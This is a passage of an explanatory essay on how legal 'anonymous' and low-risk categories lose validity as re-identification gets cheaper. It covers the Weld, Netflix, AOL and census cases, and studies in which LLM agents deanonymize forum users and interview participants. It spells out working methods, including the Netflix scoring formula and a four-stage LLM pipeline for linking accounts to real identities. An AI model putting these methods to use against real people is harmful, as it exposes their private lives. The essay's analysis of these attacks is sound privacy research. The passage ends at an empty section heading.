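# How legal categories based on technical infeasibility lose their validity as AI improves

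## What it means for a rule to depend on something being infeasible

Many legal rules divide things into a safe category and a regulated one. Some draw the line where they do because lawmakers believe that a certain harmful act is impossible or too expensive to be worth doing. Privacy law lets hospitals share records without names because matching them to patients seems too hard. Some rules on artificial intelligence (AI) impose fewer requirements on models trained with little computing power because such models seem too weak to do much damage. A belief of this kind is an *infeasibility assumption*. The rule depends on this assumption, though it seldom appears in the text, and better technology can make it false without any change to the text.

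Neuroscientists often post MRI scans in public repositories so that others can reuse them. Before posting, they delete names and other identifying fields. A structural scan of the head also includes the face, so they use software to blur it or cut it away, which is called defacing. Under US rules the result counts as de-identified, and some repositories let anyone download it. Face recognition has since improved. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) describes two studies that used commercial software to match photographs of volunteers to their scans. With intact scans, the software matched 83% of volunteers correctly in 2019 and 97% with a 2021 version. The newer version also matched 10% of the scans that two common defacing tools had processed, and up to 38% once the experimenters had filled in the missing region with an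 average face. The second study's pool held only 157 people, which is far easier to search than a city. Even so, a defaced scan posted in 2015 is easier to re-identify now than it was then, although the file hasn't changed.

The word "anonymous" here covers a harm, a test and an assumption. The harm is that somebody learns a named person's diagnosis or family history, which may be stored in the repository with the scan. No regulator can measure that in advance, so the rule relies on a test that a clerk can carry out, which is whether the file still contains anything on a list of identifiers. The rule treats passing this test as protection against the harm because it assumes that identifying the person from the remaining data would take more effort than it is worth to anyone. Inspecting the file cannot show whether that assumption still holds, because it depends on the available software,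 the photographs online and who might be curious.

Three kinds of AI rules depend on the assumption that something is infeasible. Data privacy rules exempt text and records once names are removed, on the assumption that no person or machine can easily restore them. Risk classes give some systems and models lighter duties because of their declared purpose, or because tests found them unable to do something harmful, on the assumption that this will stay true. Thresholds, defined by an amount of training computation or a described ability, are based on the assumption that a model below them cannot give serious help to someone who wants, for example, to build a weapon.

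### Costs the law relies on without writing them down

American courts use the term *practical obscurity* when information that is not secret is protected only by the effort of finding or combining it. The term comes from a dispute that began in 1978, when the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that defends journalists' access to information, and the CBS reporter Robert Schakne asked the FBI for the "rap sheets" (records of arrests, charges and convictions) of four brothers whom Pennsylvania authorities linked to organised crime. Those details were already public at county level, but the FBI had begun to compile them on a computer. *Out of sight, out of bounds* (The News Media & The Law, 2009) explains that without the FBI's file, a reporter would have had to visit courthouses and sheriffs' offices in several counties.

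An appeals court ordered disclosure of the rap sheet, partly because the public could already see the individual entries. In March 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It found a privacy interest in the difficulty of gathering the facts, because a compilation exposes a person in a way that the scattered facts do not. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the Court held that for rap sheets this interest "will always be high", and it allowed agencies to withhold them as a category, without weighing each case.

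County records were obscure because they were on paper, so their obscurity was not certain to last. The Supreme Court's 1989 ruling in Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee kept the FBI's file closed, but it did not stop counties from putting their own records online. In 2004 Utah's Judicial Council considered whether to do this with court records. It granted that practical obscurity, the privacy records have because they are hard to get, might turn out to be a "quaint, Luddite notion", but said that for the time being it helped to balance access against privacy. The council still recommended online access. This account comes from The News Media & The Law, the magazine of the Reporters Committee, which lost the 1989 case and is critical of the doctrine. Its account is hard to fault on this point, since the council recommended making records easier to get while knowing that the difficulty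 of getting them protected people.

Usually nobody knows that a rule depends on something being infeasible. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argues that society relies on a class of practical obstacles he calls latent structural constraints. These are by-products of the state of technology, unlike explicit constraints such as fences, which people build to keep others out. His example is the social security number buried in a court file. To find it, someone had to go to the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through thousands of pages. This was tedious enough to protect the numbers without a law, so the question of passing one hardly came up. Searchable court websites then removed the work. Surden also mentions secretly sequencing a person's DNA to look for disease risks, which in 2007 was prevented only by its cost; companies now sell sequencing by post.

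Surden argues that removing such a barrier is like repealing a privacy law. Everyone would see that a repeal had taken away a right, but a cheaper scanner or search engine can have the same effect without a bill or a vote. He adds that officials rarely ask what is preventing an unwanted behaviour as long as something is, and that the protection has often gone by the time the public debates the matter.

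Surden was mostly concerned with conduct that no rule addressed. Anonymised data and low-risk AI systems are different because a rule does exist and gives them a label. The label adds no protection. The rule still depends on a practical difficulty that it doesn't state, and people now have an official reason to think someone is monitoring that difficulty.

### When the assumption fails

A small model makes the timing clearer. Let *c(t)* be the cost of a successful attack on one item at time *t*, and *v* the value of success to an attacker. A regulator labels the item safe at time 0 because *c(0)* is greater than *v*. Suppose the cost halves every *h* years. Then

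c(t) = c(0) × 2^(−t/h)

and the assumption fails when the cost has fallen to *v*, which happens at

t* = h × log₂(c(0)/v).

In a hypothetical example, an attack initially costs $500, success is worth $20, and the cost halves every year. After four years the attack costs $31.25 and is still unprofitable. It becomes profitable after about 4.6 years (log₂ 25). By year ten it costs 49 cents, but the legal label has not changed.

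Because of the logarithm, extra caution at the start adds little time. Making the data twice as hard to attack postpones the failure by one year, and making it ten times as hard postpones it by a little over three. How fast the cost falls matters much more. If it halves every six months, the original 4.6 years shrink to 2.3.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) paid between 1 and 4 dollars per profile to have AI agents identify users of the forum Hacker News from profiles stripped of direct identifiers. The agents named 226 of 338 correctly, at roughly 1.50 to 6 dollars per correct name. These users had linked their accounts to their real names before the experimenters removed the links, so someone who was trying to hide would be harder to find. Lermen and colleagues note that the agents relied on clues a skilled investigator would also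 spot, so the change was in the price. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that anonymity held up in the past because breaking it took expertise and tedious checking.

The smooth curve is a simplification. Better tools lower *c*, but so does the accumulation of other information available for matching, which is why Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, follow the legal scholar Paul Ohm in calling guarantees of anonymity "temporally unstable". *c* can also rise. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants* that Microsoft has begun to restrict the face recognition service that matched the brain scans. An attacker without a substitute is worse off than before. *v* also varies from person to person. A stranger's medical record may be worth very little and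 a senator's a great deal, so a dataset loses its anonymity one person at a time, starting with the people whom someone most wants to find.

The model also fits Surden's description of a slow erosion and a sudden loss of protection. The cost of an attack can fall for years with no visible effect, because an attack that yields 20 dollars is unprofitable whether it costs 500 dollars or 100. Behaviour changes once the cost falls below 20 dollars.

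### Why nobody notices

*Silent erosion* begins when something a rule assumes is infeasible becomes feasible. The assumption is now false, but the label and its legal effects remain, and no one is required to notice. The change can go unnoticed partly because attackers do not reveal what they have done. Someone who has matched a record to a name can use it for blackmail or to quietly refuse insurance, and the victim cannot trace the damage back to a dataset.

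Once data are labeled de-identified, monitoring also ends. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, places no restrictions on the use or disclosure of de-identified health information. Under the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on human subjects, studies of data that are not individually identifiable need neither new consent nor review by an ethics board. The people best placed to check whether re-identification is still infeasible therefore never see the data.

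Organisations benefit when the data they hold are labelled de-identified. Geist writes in *Is Data De-Identification Dead?* that modern privacy regulation rests on the premise that organisations can use, disclose and commercialise such data without compromising privacy. Reopening the question of whether the data are identifiable puts those uses at risk. In *The Trouble with Guarantees*, the pseudonymous essayist aninformedcitizen (2026) imagines a British university that has run an anonymous health study for fifteen years and now suspects that its data are identifiable. It can ask every participant for consent again and lose many of them, delete the study, or carry on and hope nothing goes wrong. Carrying on is plainly the easiest option, although the essayist is not a lawyer and European exemptions for research might make the choice less stark.

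Under HIPAA, a published re-identification attack need not force a review of whether data still counts as de-identified. A hospital loses the benefit of the law's standard deletion list if it has "actual knowledge" that the remaining data could identify someone. But official guidance, which Jwa and colleagues summarise, holds that knowing about studies of re-identification methods does not necessarily count as actual knowledge. There is a decent reason for this, since the list is meant to be simple and hospitals cannot assume that every recipient has a laboratory's skills. Data can therefore keep its legal status as de-identified even as published evidence accumulates that deleting the listed details may not prevent identification.

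The law review article *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that legislators tend to act only on large losses of privacy, not on the small ones it calls "privacy nicks". A cost that drops by a few dollars a year is therefore unlikely to prompt them to act.

Since its 2018 revision, the Common Rule has required federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. On the invented numbers above, reviewers in year four would find that an attack costs $31.25 and gains $20, and they would be right to approve the label. The assumption would fail about eight months later, more than three years before the next review.

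Findings of safety become outdated in the same way. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested whether language models could identify people in anonymised Swiss court rulings and judged the risk minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases. They hoped the result would encourage courts to publish more. That judgment may have been right in 2023, but a ruling published in reliance on it stays public even if later models can identify the people in it.

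### Fixed tests, moving tests and two kinds of error

HIPAA's deletion list is a *fixed test*, a legal test stated in set terms. It has 18 identifiers, which a records office can check without hiring a statistician. The result of a *moving test* depends on the technology available when someone applies it. For example, the test in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is whether anyone could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and available technology. In the model's terms, the European test depends on *c(t)*, whereas the American list is based on *c(0)*.

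A moving test has its own weaknesses. People disagree about what is reasonably likely, so data holders cannot be sure whether the rule covers their data. The result is also updated only when someone applies the test again. A company that last applied it in 2018 is no better informed today than one that checked its data against a fixed list, and its data may have become regulated without its knowledge.

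Any rule that uses a stand-in for its real aim makes mistakes in both directions. Surden's example is the speed limit. If the aim is safe driving, a limit of 65 miles per hour catches a careful driver doing 67 on an empty road and misses a reckless one doing 60 in fog. Lawyers call the rule over-inclusive in the first case and under-inclusive in the second. Lawmakers accept some of both in exchange for a rule that people can follow. This trade-off gets worse as attacks become easier, because a category meant for safe things includes more dangerous ones each year. Lawmakers can narrow the category, but the rule then catches more harmless things.

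How far to tighten a rule should depend on evidence, and the brain scans show how easy this is to misjudge. Jwa and colleagues simulated how match rates change when an attacker must search a realistic population. For defaced scans, accuracy fell from 9.6% among 157 people to 0.8% among 6,500, roughly the number of Black women aged 25 to 29 in the Pittsburgh area, and to 0.03% among the area's 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49. They conclude that moving all such scans behind access controls would hinder science considerably and protect few people. They read European law as already treating the same scans as personal data, with all the duties that follow.

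The simulation used random numbers in place of faces and assumed the accuracy of 2021 software, so it measures how hard an attack was at one date. For an attacker skilled enough to fill in the missing faces, accuracy among those 6,500 women was 8.6%, which Jwa and colleagues themselves call concerning.

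## How supposedly anonymous records were linked back to people

In most of the best-known re-identification attacks, someone compared a table of unnamed records with one that included names. Computer scientists call this a linkage attack, and it doesn't require technology as specialised as face recognition.

Suppose a hospital deletes its patients' names and publishes the following records, which are invented:

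| ZIP code | Birth date | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02138 | 14 March 1951 | F | asthma |
| 02139 | 2 September 1953 | F | diabetes |
| 02138 | 30 July 1962 | M | HIV |
| 02139 | 11 January 1968 | M | HIV |

The attacker then gets another table that does contain names, such as a list of registered voters. The list has no diagnoses, but like the hospital table it gives each person's ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date and sex. The attacker looks for a combination of these three values that occurs only once in each table. If Ruth Hale is the only woman on the list who was born on 14 March 1951 and lives in 02138, the attacker concludes that she has asthma.

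A birth date or a ZIP code doesn't identify anyone by itself, but several such fields together may. These fields are called *quasi-identifiers*, and they don't have to be demographic. Latanya Sweeney, the computer scientist who made this kind of re-identification famous, says in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that any unique combination of fields can identify a person if it appears in both a dataset with names and one without.

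The conclusion can still be wrong, because a woman who never registered to vote might share Hale's birth date and ZIP code, and the asthma record might be hers. Much of the later dispute is about how often this happens.

### Why three fields are often enough

A few fields in a record produce a very large number of combinations. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) counted them for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts. With 365 birthdays, 100 birth years, two sexes and five ZIP codes, there were 365,000 possible combinations but only 54,805 voters, so most voters had a unique combination.

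The country as a whole looks similar. In 1990 the average ZIP code had about 8,500 residents. Allowing for a lifespan of 76 years, each ZIP code had 55,480 possible combinations of birth date and sex (365 × 76 × 2). If people spread evenly over ZIP codes and ages, the chance that nobody else in the ZIP code shared a given resident's combination would be

(1 − 1/55,480)^8,500 ≈ 0.86.

The true share of unique people is lower than it would be if people were spread evenly, because many live in ZIP codes with far more residents than average and students concentrate in college towns.

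Sweeney's own estimate was 87%, which became one of the most quoted numbers in privacy research. She compared the census count for each age group in each ZIP code with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex, which is 4,380 for ages 19 to 24. If a ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer residents of that age, she counted all of them as probably unique, and if it had more, she counted none. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used a formula for how often birthdays coincide by chance and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap, but suspected that the 1990 census tables gave ages too coarsely. Sweeney's counting rule probably contributed. She would have counted all 4,000 young adults in a ZIP code as unique, but if they were spread at random across the 4,380 combinations, only about 40% of them would be alone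 in theirs.

Golle also showed that the risk falls sharply when a data holder releases less detail. Giving only the month and year of birth instead of the full date reduces the share of unique people from 63% to about 4%, and giving only the year reduces it to 0.2%.

### Governor Weld's hospital record

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts gave researchers hospital data on about 135,000 patients, without names or addresses. Governor William Weld assured the public that patients' privacy was safe. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars. Six people on it had Weld's birth date, three of those were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. Using his birth date, sex and ZIP code, she found his hospital record and sent it to his office.

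The usual account of how Sweeney identified Weld's medical records comes from the law professor Paul Ohm. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) corrects a mistake in it. Ohm gives Cambridge 54,000 residents, which is roughly the number of people on the voter list. The city had almost 100,000, so the list covered only about 55% of them. An unregistered man could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code without Sweeney knowing. Using the 2000 census count of 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, Barth-Jones calculated a 62% chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday.

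That figure is probably too low. The list had already ruled out every other registered man, so only unregistered men could have caused a mistake. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of the city's voting-age residents were not on the list. If the same was true of these 174 men, about 61 were unregistered. The chance that none of those 61 shared Weld's birthday is about 85%.

Barth-Jones's better argument is that Sweeney did not need the voter list. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, in front of television cameras. Newspapers named the hospital, described the tests and reported that he went home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone who had read the papers could have picked out his record. This made Weld unusually easy to identify, but it hardly makes the data look safer, because the newspapers, like the voter list, linked his name to details that were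 also in the hospital file.

Sweeney later tried the same three fields on ordinary people. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes her attack on profiles from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share their DNA data. Of 1,130 volunteers, 579 had given a ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of the 579, or 42%, which is about half the rate expected from the 87% figure. The project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as correct.

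### k-anonymity, the first repair

If unique combinations are the problem, the natural repair is to get rid of them. A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least *k* records. The data holder makes values vaguer, or deletes them, until this is true. Here is the invented hospital table again, now with *k* = 2:

| ZIP code | Born | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
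| 0213x | 1950s | F | asthma |
| 0213x | 1950s | F | diabetes |
| 0213x | 1960s | M | HIV |
| 0213x | 1960s | M | HIV |

Ruth Hale now fits two records, and an attacker with only the voter list cannot tell which is hers. But both men in the table have HIV, so anyone who knows that a certain man is in it learns his diagnosis without working out which row is his. A later refinement called l-diversity addresses this by requiring each group to contain several different sensitive values.

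It does not help Hale, whose group already has two diagnoses. A colleague who knows that she isn't diabetic can cross out the second row and is left with asthma. Her protection depended on the hospital's guess about what other people know. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) makes the general point that k-anonymity requires the publisher to decide in advance which fields an attacker could have. That decision assumes it is infeasible for an attacker to get the other fields, and the assumption can fail when somebody puts new information online.

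K-anonymity failed to protect students of edX, an online course provider that published k-anonymised data about them. Lauradoux, Curelariu and Lodie (2023), in *Re-identification attacks and data protection law*, describe how the computer scientist Aloni Cohen combined the data with information from LinkedIn, where people list their education. Cohen could identify people who had signed up for a course, including some who had started and failed, which they had presumably not put on LinkedIn. Lestyán, Letrone and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymity-washing*, find that organisations still widely rely on k-anonymity and l-diversity.

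### Searches, films and journeys

A hospital table has a handful of fields that an outsider might know, but records of behaviour can have thousands, and nobody can predict which ones will identify a person.

In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of more than 650,000 users. It left the queries unchanged but replaced each user's name with a consistent number, so all of one person's searches remained linked. Two *New York Times* reporters identified user 4417749. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* that this was not very hard, because the user had searched for her own name and town. AOL's chief technology officer lost their job as a result, but one case is no basis for estimating how many other users the reporters could have identified.

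A few months later the film rental company Netflix released 100 million ratings by about 480,000 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better recommendation system. The data contained only ratings and dates. Netflix assured contestants that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify their records, because it had published only a small sample and had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the extent of the alterations by comparing the data with the rating histories of two acquaintances. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one, and 5 of 229 for the other.

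Their attack starts with a few films that the target is known to have watched, with approximate ratings and dates. It gives every record in the dataset a score:

score = sum over the known films of w × (closeness of rating + closeness of date), where w = 1/log(number of subscribers who rated the film).

The weight *w* is larger for films that fewer subscribers have rated, because knowing that someone has seen a rare film helps more to identify them. A film that 100 subscribers have rated gets two and a half times the weight of one that 100,000 have rated.

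The record with the highest score might belong to a stranger with similar taste, because Netflix had published the records of about one-eighth of its subscribers and the target might not be among them. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore measured the gap between the best and second-best scores. If the gap was less than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, the algorithm reported no match. To test this rule, they ran the attack on a record, deleted it from the data and ran the attack again. In most cases the algorithm found the record the first time and reported no match the second.

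An attacker who knew eight of a person's film ratings, with dates accurate to within 14 days, could single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to single out 68%. Without any dates, an attacker who knew six of eight films outside the 500 most popular could single out 84%.

These percentages assume that the attacker already knows something about the person, so they don't measure the share of Netflix customers a stranger could name. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested that only in a small trial with a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, who rate films publicly. Two of them matched Netflix records, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations. The gap was no more than 2 for nearly all the others. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be coincidence. Each match revealed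 films that the person had rated only in private, including some about politics and religion.

k-anonymity is no use here. Most subscribers had no close counterpart anywhere in the data, even if one looked only at which films they had rated and ignored the scores. To make their records look alike, Netflix would have had to blur away the differences in taste that the contest was about.

People's movements are just as distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people in what The Journalist's Resource describes as a small European country. The data gave each person's location by the hour, to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the data coarser protected people surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power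 of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would retain about four-fifths of the uniqueness.

Adding more people to a location dataset does not make each person much harder to single out. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that in a population of 20 million, four points would still single out at least 73% of people, and five points at least 90%. As with the Netflix records, a unique trace does not by itself reveal a person's name. The attacker still has to know where the target was on four occasions. A colleague or former partner may well know this, but a stranger usually doesn't.

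### Samples and totals

Data holders often argue that people are protected when a dataset covers only part of the population. If a health insurer publishes the records of 1% of its customers and one record fits John Doe, it might belong to someone else who shares his characteristics. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) measures how much protection this uncertainty gives.

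Their model learns from the sample how common each attribute is and how the attributes go together. From this it estimates *p*, the probability that a randomly chosen person has exactly Doe's combination. In a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else has it is

(1 − p)^(n−1).

A match is somewhat more likely to be correct than the combination is to be unique, because an attacker choosing between two people who share it is still right half the time. Rocher and colleagues estimated a 58% chance that Weld's combination was unique and a 77% chance that a match to him was correct. Like Barth-Jones's figure, their estimate does not account for the men whom the voter list had ruled out. If the hospital data had also included the number of children (Weld had five), the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

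The model did well in tests on populations whose full records were available. When Rocher and colleagues trained it on 1% of the US records, about 5% of the people it rated as more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique. An attacker can therefore tell which matches to trust, which seriously weakens the argument from incomplete data.

The paper is best known for the claim in its abstract that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The detailed results give this figure for Massachusetts, where it is the model's estimate of the share of people whose combination of attributes is unique. Rocher and colleagues did not actually identify that share of people. To do so, an attacker would need all 15 attributes for each person from another source, recorded the same way as in the dataset. The estimate does show that a detailed record can single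 out almost anyone, and some datasets on the market are far more detailed. Rocher and colleagues mention one sold by the data broker Experian, with 248 attributes per household.

Readers can sometimes work out individual records from summary statistics alone. For example, the published tables for a street with one male and two female residents might give an average age of 30, a median age of 30 and an average age of 20 for the female residents. The three ages add up to 90 and the female residents' ages to 40, so the man is 50. The median is 30, so one female resident is 30 and the other is 10.

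The US Census Bureau tested whether it could identify people from the published tables of its own 2010 census. John Abowd, then its chief scientist, described the results to a federal court in 2021. From the tables, the bureau rebuilt a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people counted, and 46% of these records agreed exactly with the confidential ones. It then matched the rebuilt records to commercial files that included names. This produced about 138 million matches, of which 52 million, or 17% of the population, were correct. An outsider would have had trouble telling which matches were correct. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that chance alone would produce most of the agreement between rebuilt and real records, because a large block has residents of nearly every age. The bureau was worried enough by its results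 to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy, which limits what published figures can reveal about any one person.

### Ohm and his critics

In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), Ohm concluded from the Weld, AOL and Netflix cases that the legal category of anonymised data had failed. He reasoned that if film ratings can identify someone, almost any data can, so lawmakers will never finish listing the fields that must be deleted. He held that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous but not both. He also expected the problem to get worse over time, because each successful attack gives attackers more information for the next one. In Narayanan and Shmatikov's example, once someone has linked a Netflix record to a real name, the subscriber risks being recognised when discussing the same films under a new pseudonym.

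El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 14 studies in which someone had re-identified people. On average the attackers identified 26% of the records, but many of the datasets were small and the confidence interval ran from about 5% to 48%. In 12 of the 14 studies, the data holder had not followed any recognised standard for de-identifying data. Weld's record, for example, still had his full birth date and five-digit ZIP code, and HIPAA's deletion list now requires hospitals to remove or shorten both. The only attack on health data that met the HIPAA standard correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%.

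This reply is strong for health tables, though it rests on one experiment. At that rate, a file of ten million patients would expose about 1,300 of them. The reply is weaker for other data. El Emam and colleagues say the Netflix release would have failed the HIPAA standard because it included dates. But deleting the dates would not have made it anonymous, since Narayanan and Shmatikov could single out 84% of records without them. The reviewers also had a professional interest in the answer. All four did consulting work on de-identification, and *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics. This is no reason to doubt their count, because anyone can repeat it from the published studies.

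The legal scholar Jane Yakowitz was more concerned about losing useful research data. In *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011), she argued that anonymised research data are a shared resource of great social value, and that the danger to individuals rarely if ever materialises. She and Barth-Jones argued similarly during a Supreme Court dispute over a Vermont law restricting the use of prescription records for marketing to doctors. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Risk of Re-Identification through Health Data*, they warned of disastrous consequences for medical research.

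It is hard to say how rare harm from re-identification is. The lack of documented victims is weak evidence that there are none, because most attackers, unlike researchers, don't publish what they do. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks in El Emam's review. The review also repeats a story about a banker who used loan applications to find out which customers were in a cancer registry, but it is only an anecdote.

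Ohm was right that deleting names is not enough, and his critics agree. He was also right about detailed records of behaviour, because no short list of deletions makes film ratings or phone locations anonymous while leaving them useful. He went too far if he meant that all anonymised data is easy to re-identify. A table with only a birth year, a sex and a large region gives an attacker very little information for identifying anyone, and the HIPAA standard seems to have been working well in 2010. Golle's estimate of 63%, which is still alarming, should replace the 87% estimate.

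The critics measured how well the attacks of their day worked, while Ohm was also predicting how later attacks would work. The figure of 2 in 15,000 comes from matching one table against another, before language models could search free text for clues, so it doesn't show whether the same records are safe now.

Both sides were mostly arguing about data that anyone could download or pass on. A data holder can instead keep the records on its own computers, admit only approved researchers and stop them from bringing in a second dataset. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 article, found no published method of re-identification that works under those conditions.

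## How language models lowered the cost of re-identification

The attacks on Weld's hospital record and the Netflix ratings worked because the attackers could compare two sets of records field by field. Most of what people write about themselves isn't arranged in fields. A woman who mentions in one forum post that she teaches in Leeds, and in another that her twins have just started school, has revealed several quasi-identifiers, but until recently a person had to pick them out. This took hours per target, so investigators did it only for people they thought were worth the effort, and practical obscurity protected everyone else. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, can now pick out such details and, with access to a search engine, use them to look for the person who wrote the posts.

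### Turning text into quasi-identifiers

Language models first made it cheaper and faster to infer personal details from what people write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models comments by real Reddit users and asked for personal details about the writers. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that people had labelled 520 profiles by hand with eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 84.6% of the attributes right on its first guess. The models needed about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that people did.

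An attacker can try to identify a person by matching a list of their attributes against other tables. Because human readers supplied the correct answers, the test could not show whether models notice things that people cannot, but it did show that models make the work much cheaper. In the hypothetical example from the first section, a hundredfold drop would cut the cost of the attack from $500 to $5. Since success is worth $20, the attack would be profitable immediately instead of after 4.6 years.

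### The scientists' interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted about how people use AI at work. 125 of the interviewees were scientists. Anthropic had redacted some details, but the interviewer began by asking each scientist to describe a recent project, and research projects tend to lead to papers published under their authors' names.

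Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used one model to pick out the 24 transcripts in which scientists mentioned a published work. A second model then searched the web for each publication and rated its confidence in the match. It gave seven transcripts the highest rating, and Li checked these by hand and accepted six. Some of the works were dissertations, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

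In the seventh case, the paper still seemed to be under review, although the search had found earlier work by mostly the same team. That scientist may become identifiable when the paper is published, even if the models don't improve.

Some interviewees had criticised their colleagues, doubted their own skills or described uses of AI that an employer might forbid. Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified this in the dataset's description and, as of 8 January 2026, had done nothing further. Consent is a real defence, but Li points out that the script for the general workforce interviews included a promise that answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

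Six out of 24 is a high rate among people who had talked about their publications. Wen and Li later tested all 1,250 transcripts and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts. They found 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53, including cases where the search led to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches against a list of the real participants.

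### The main experiment

Lermen and colleagues avoided this problem in the Hacker News experiment described in the first section, because all 338 users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They gave a summary of each user's posts, without names, account handles or personal websites, to an AI agent, a model that can run web searches and decide what to do next. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave up on nearly all the rest.

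*Precision*, the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, was 90% here (226 of 251). *Recall*, the share of all targets that the attacker correctly identifies, was 67% (226 of 338). An attacker who guesses only when very sure has higher precision but lower recall.

The same kind of agent also tried to identify 33 of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews. It named 11, and Lermen and colleagues judged by hand that nine of these names were correct. They say nobody can fully verify this figure.

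An agent on the open web depends on a search engine, so it is hard to say how much of its success is due to the language model. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack that works on a fixed pool of candidates, in four stages:

1. Extract: a model reads everything an account has posted and summarises the details that might identify its owner, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Search: software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and retrieves the candidates closest to the target.
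3. Reason: a model compares the target with this shortlist and chooses one candidate or none. A stronger model then checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the attack gives every match a confidence score and keeps only those above a threshold, which the attacker can raise to avoid mistakes.

They used it to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those of 987 LinkedIn users. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix attack, describing each person by a checklist of 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. The table shows each method's recall at three levels of precision.

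| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the older method found about one person and the full attack found about 445. Most of that gain comes from the reasoning stage. Elsewhere the paper gives 33% for the same pool and precision, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the full attack found far more people either way.

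The main limitation, which Lermen and colleagues stress, is that these users were not hiding and so were easier to find than most. The experimenters also left employers, universities and the names of colleagues in the profiles. The agent did worse on 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get comments on their CVs, identifying nine (25%) with one mistake. People who had written more were also easier to match. In a test that linked Reddit users across film forums, recall at 90% precision was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

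Lermen and colleagues argue that although recall will be lower for ordinary users, a careful attacker has no reason to make wrong guesses about them more often. Even if that is true, precision can collapse when most targets have no match in the pool. Their formula shows why:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)W)

Here π is the share of targets who are in the pool, *T* is recall, *F* is the share of targets in the pool whom the attack matches to the wrong person, and *W* is the share of absent targets for whom it names someone. Suppose *T* is 50% and *F* and *W* are each 1%. Precision is 98% if every target is in the pool, but it drops to 33% if only one in a hundred is, because the attack then makes about twice as many false matches for absent targets as correct matches.

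The attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues estimate from a further Reddit test that a strict threshold would still give 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. They rightly call this a conjecture, since it would require no more than about one false match per million targets who had none, and they had only 5,000 such targets to test on.

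### Cheaper more than cleverer

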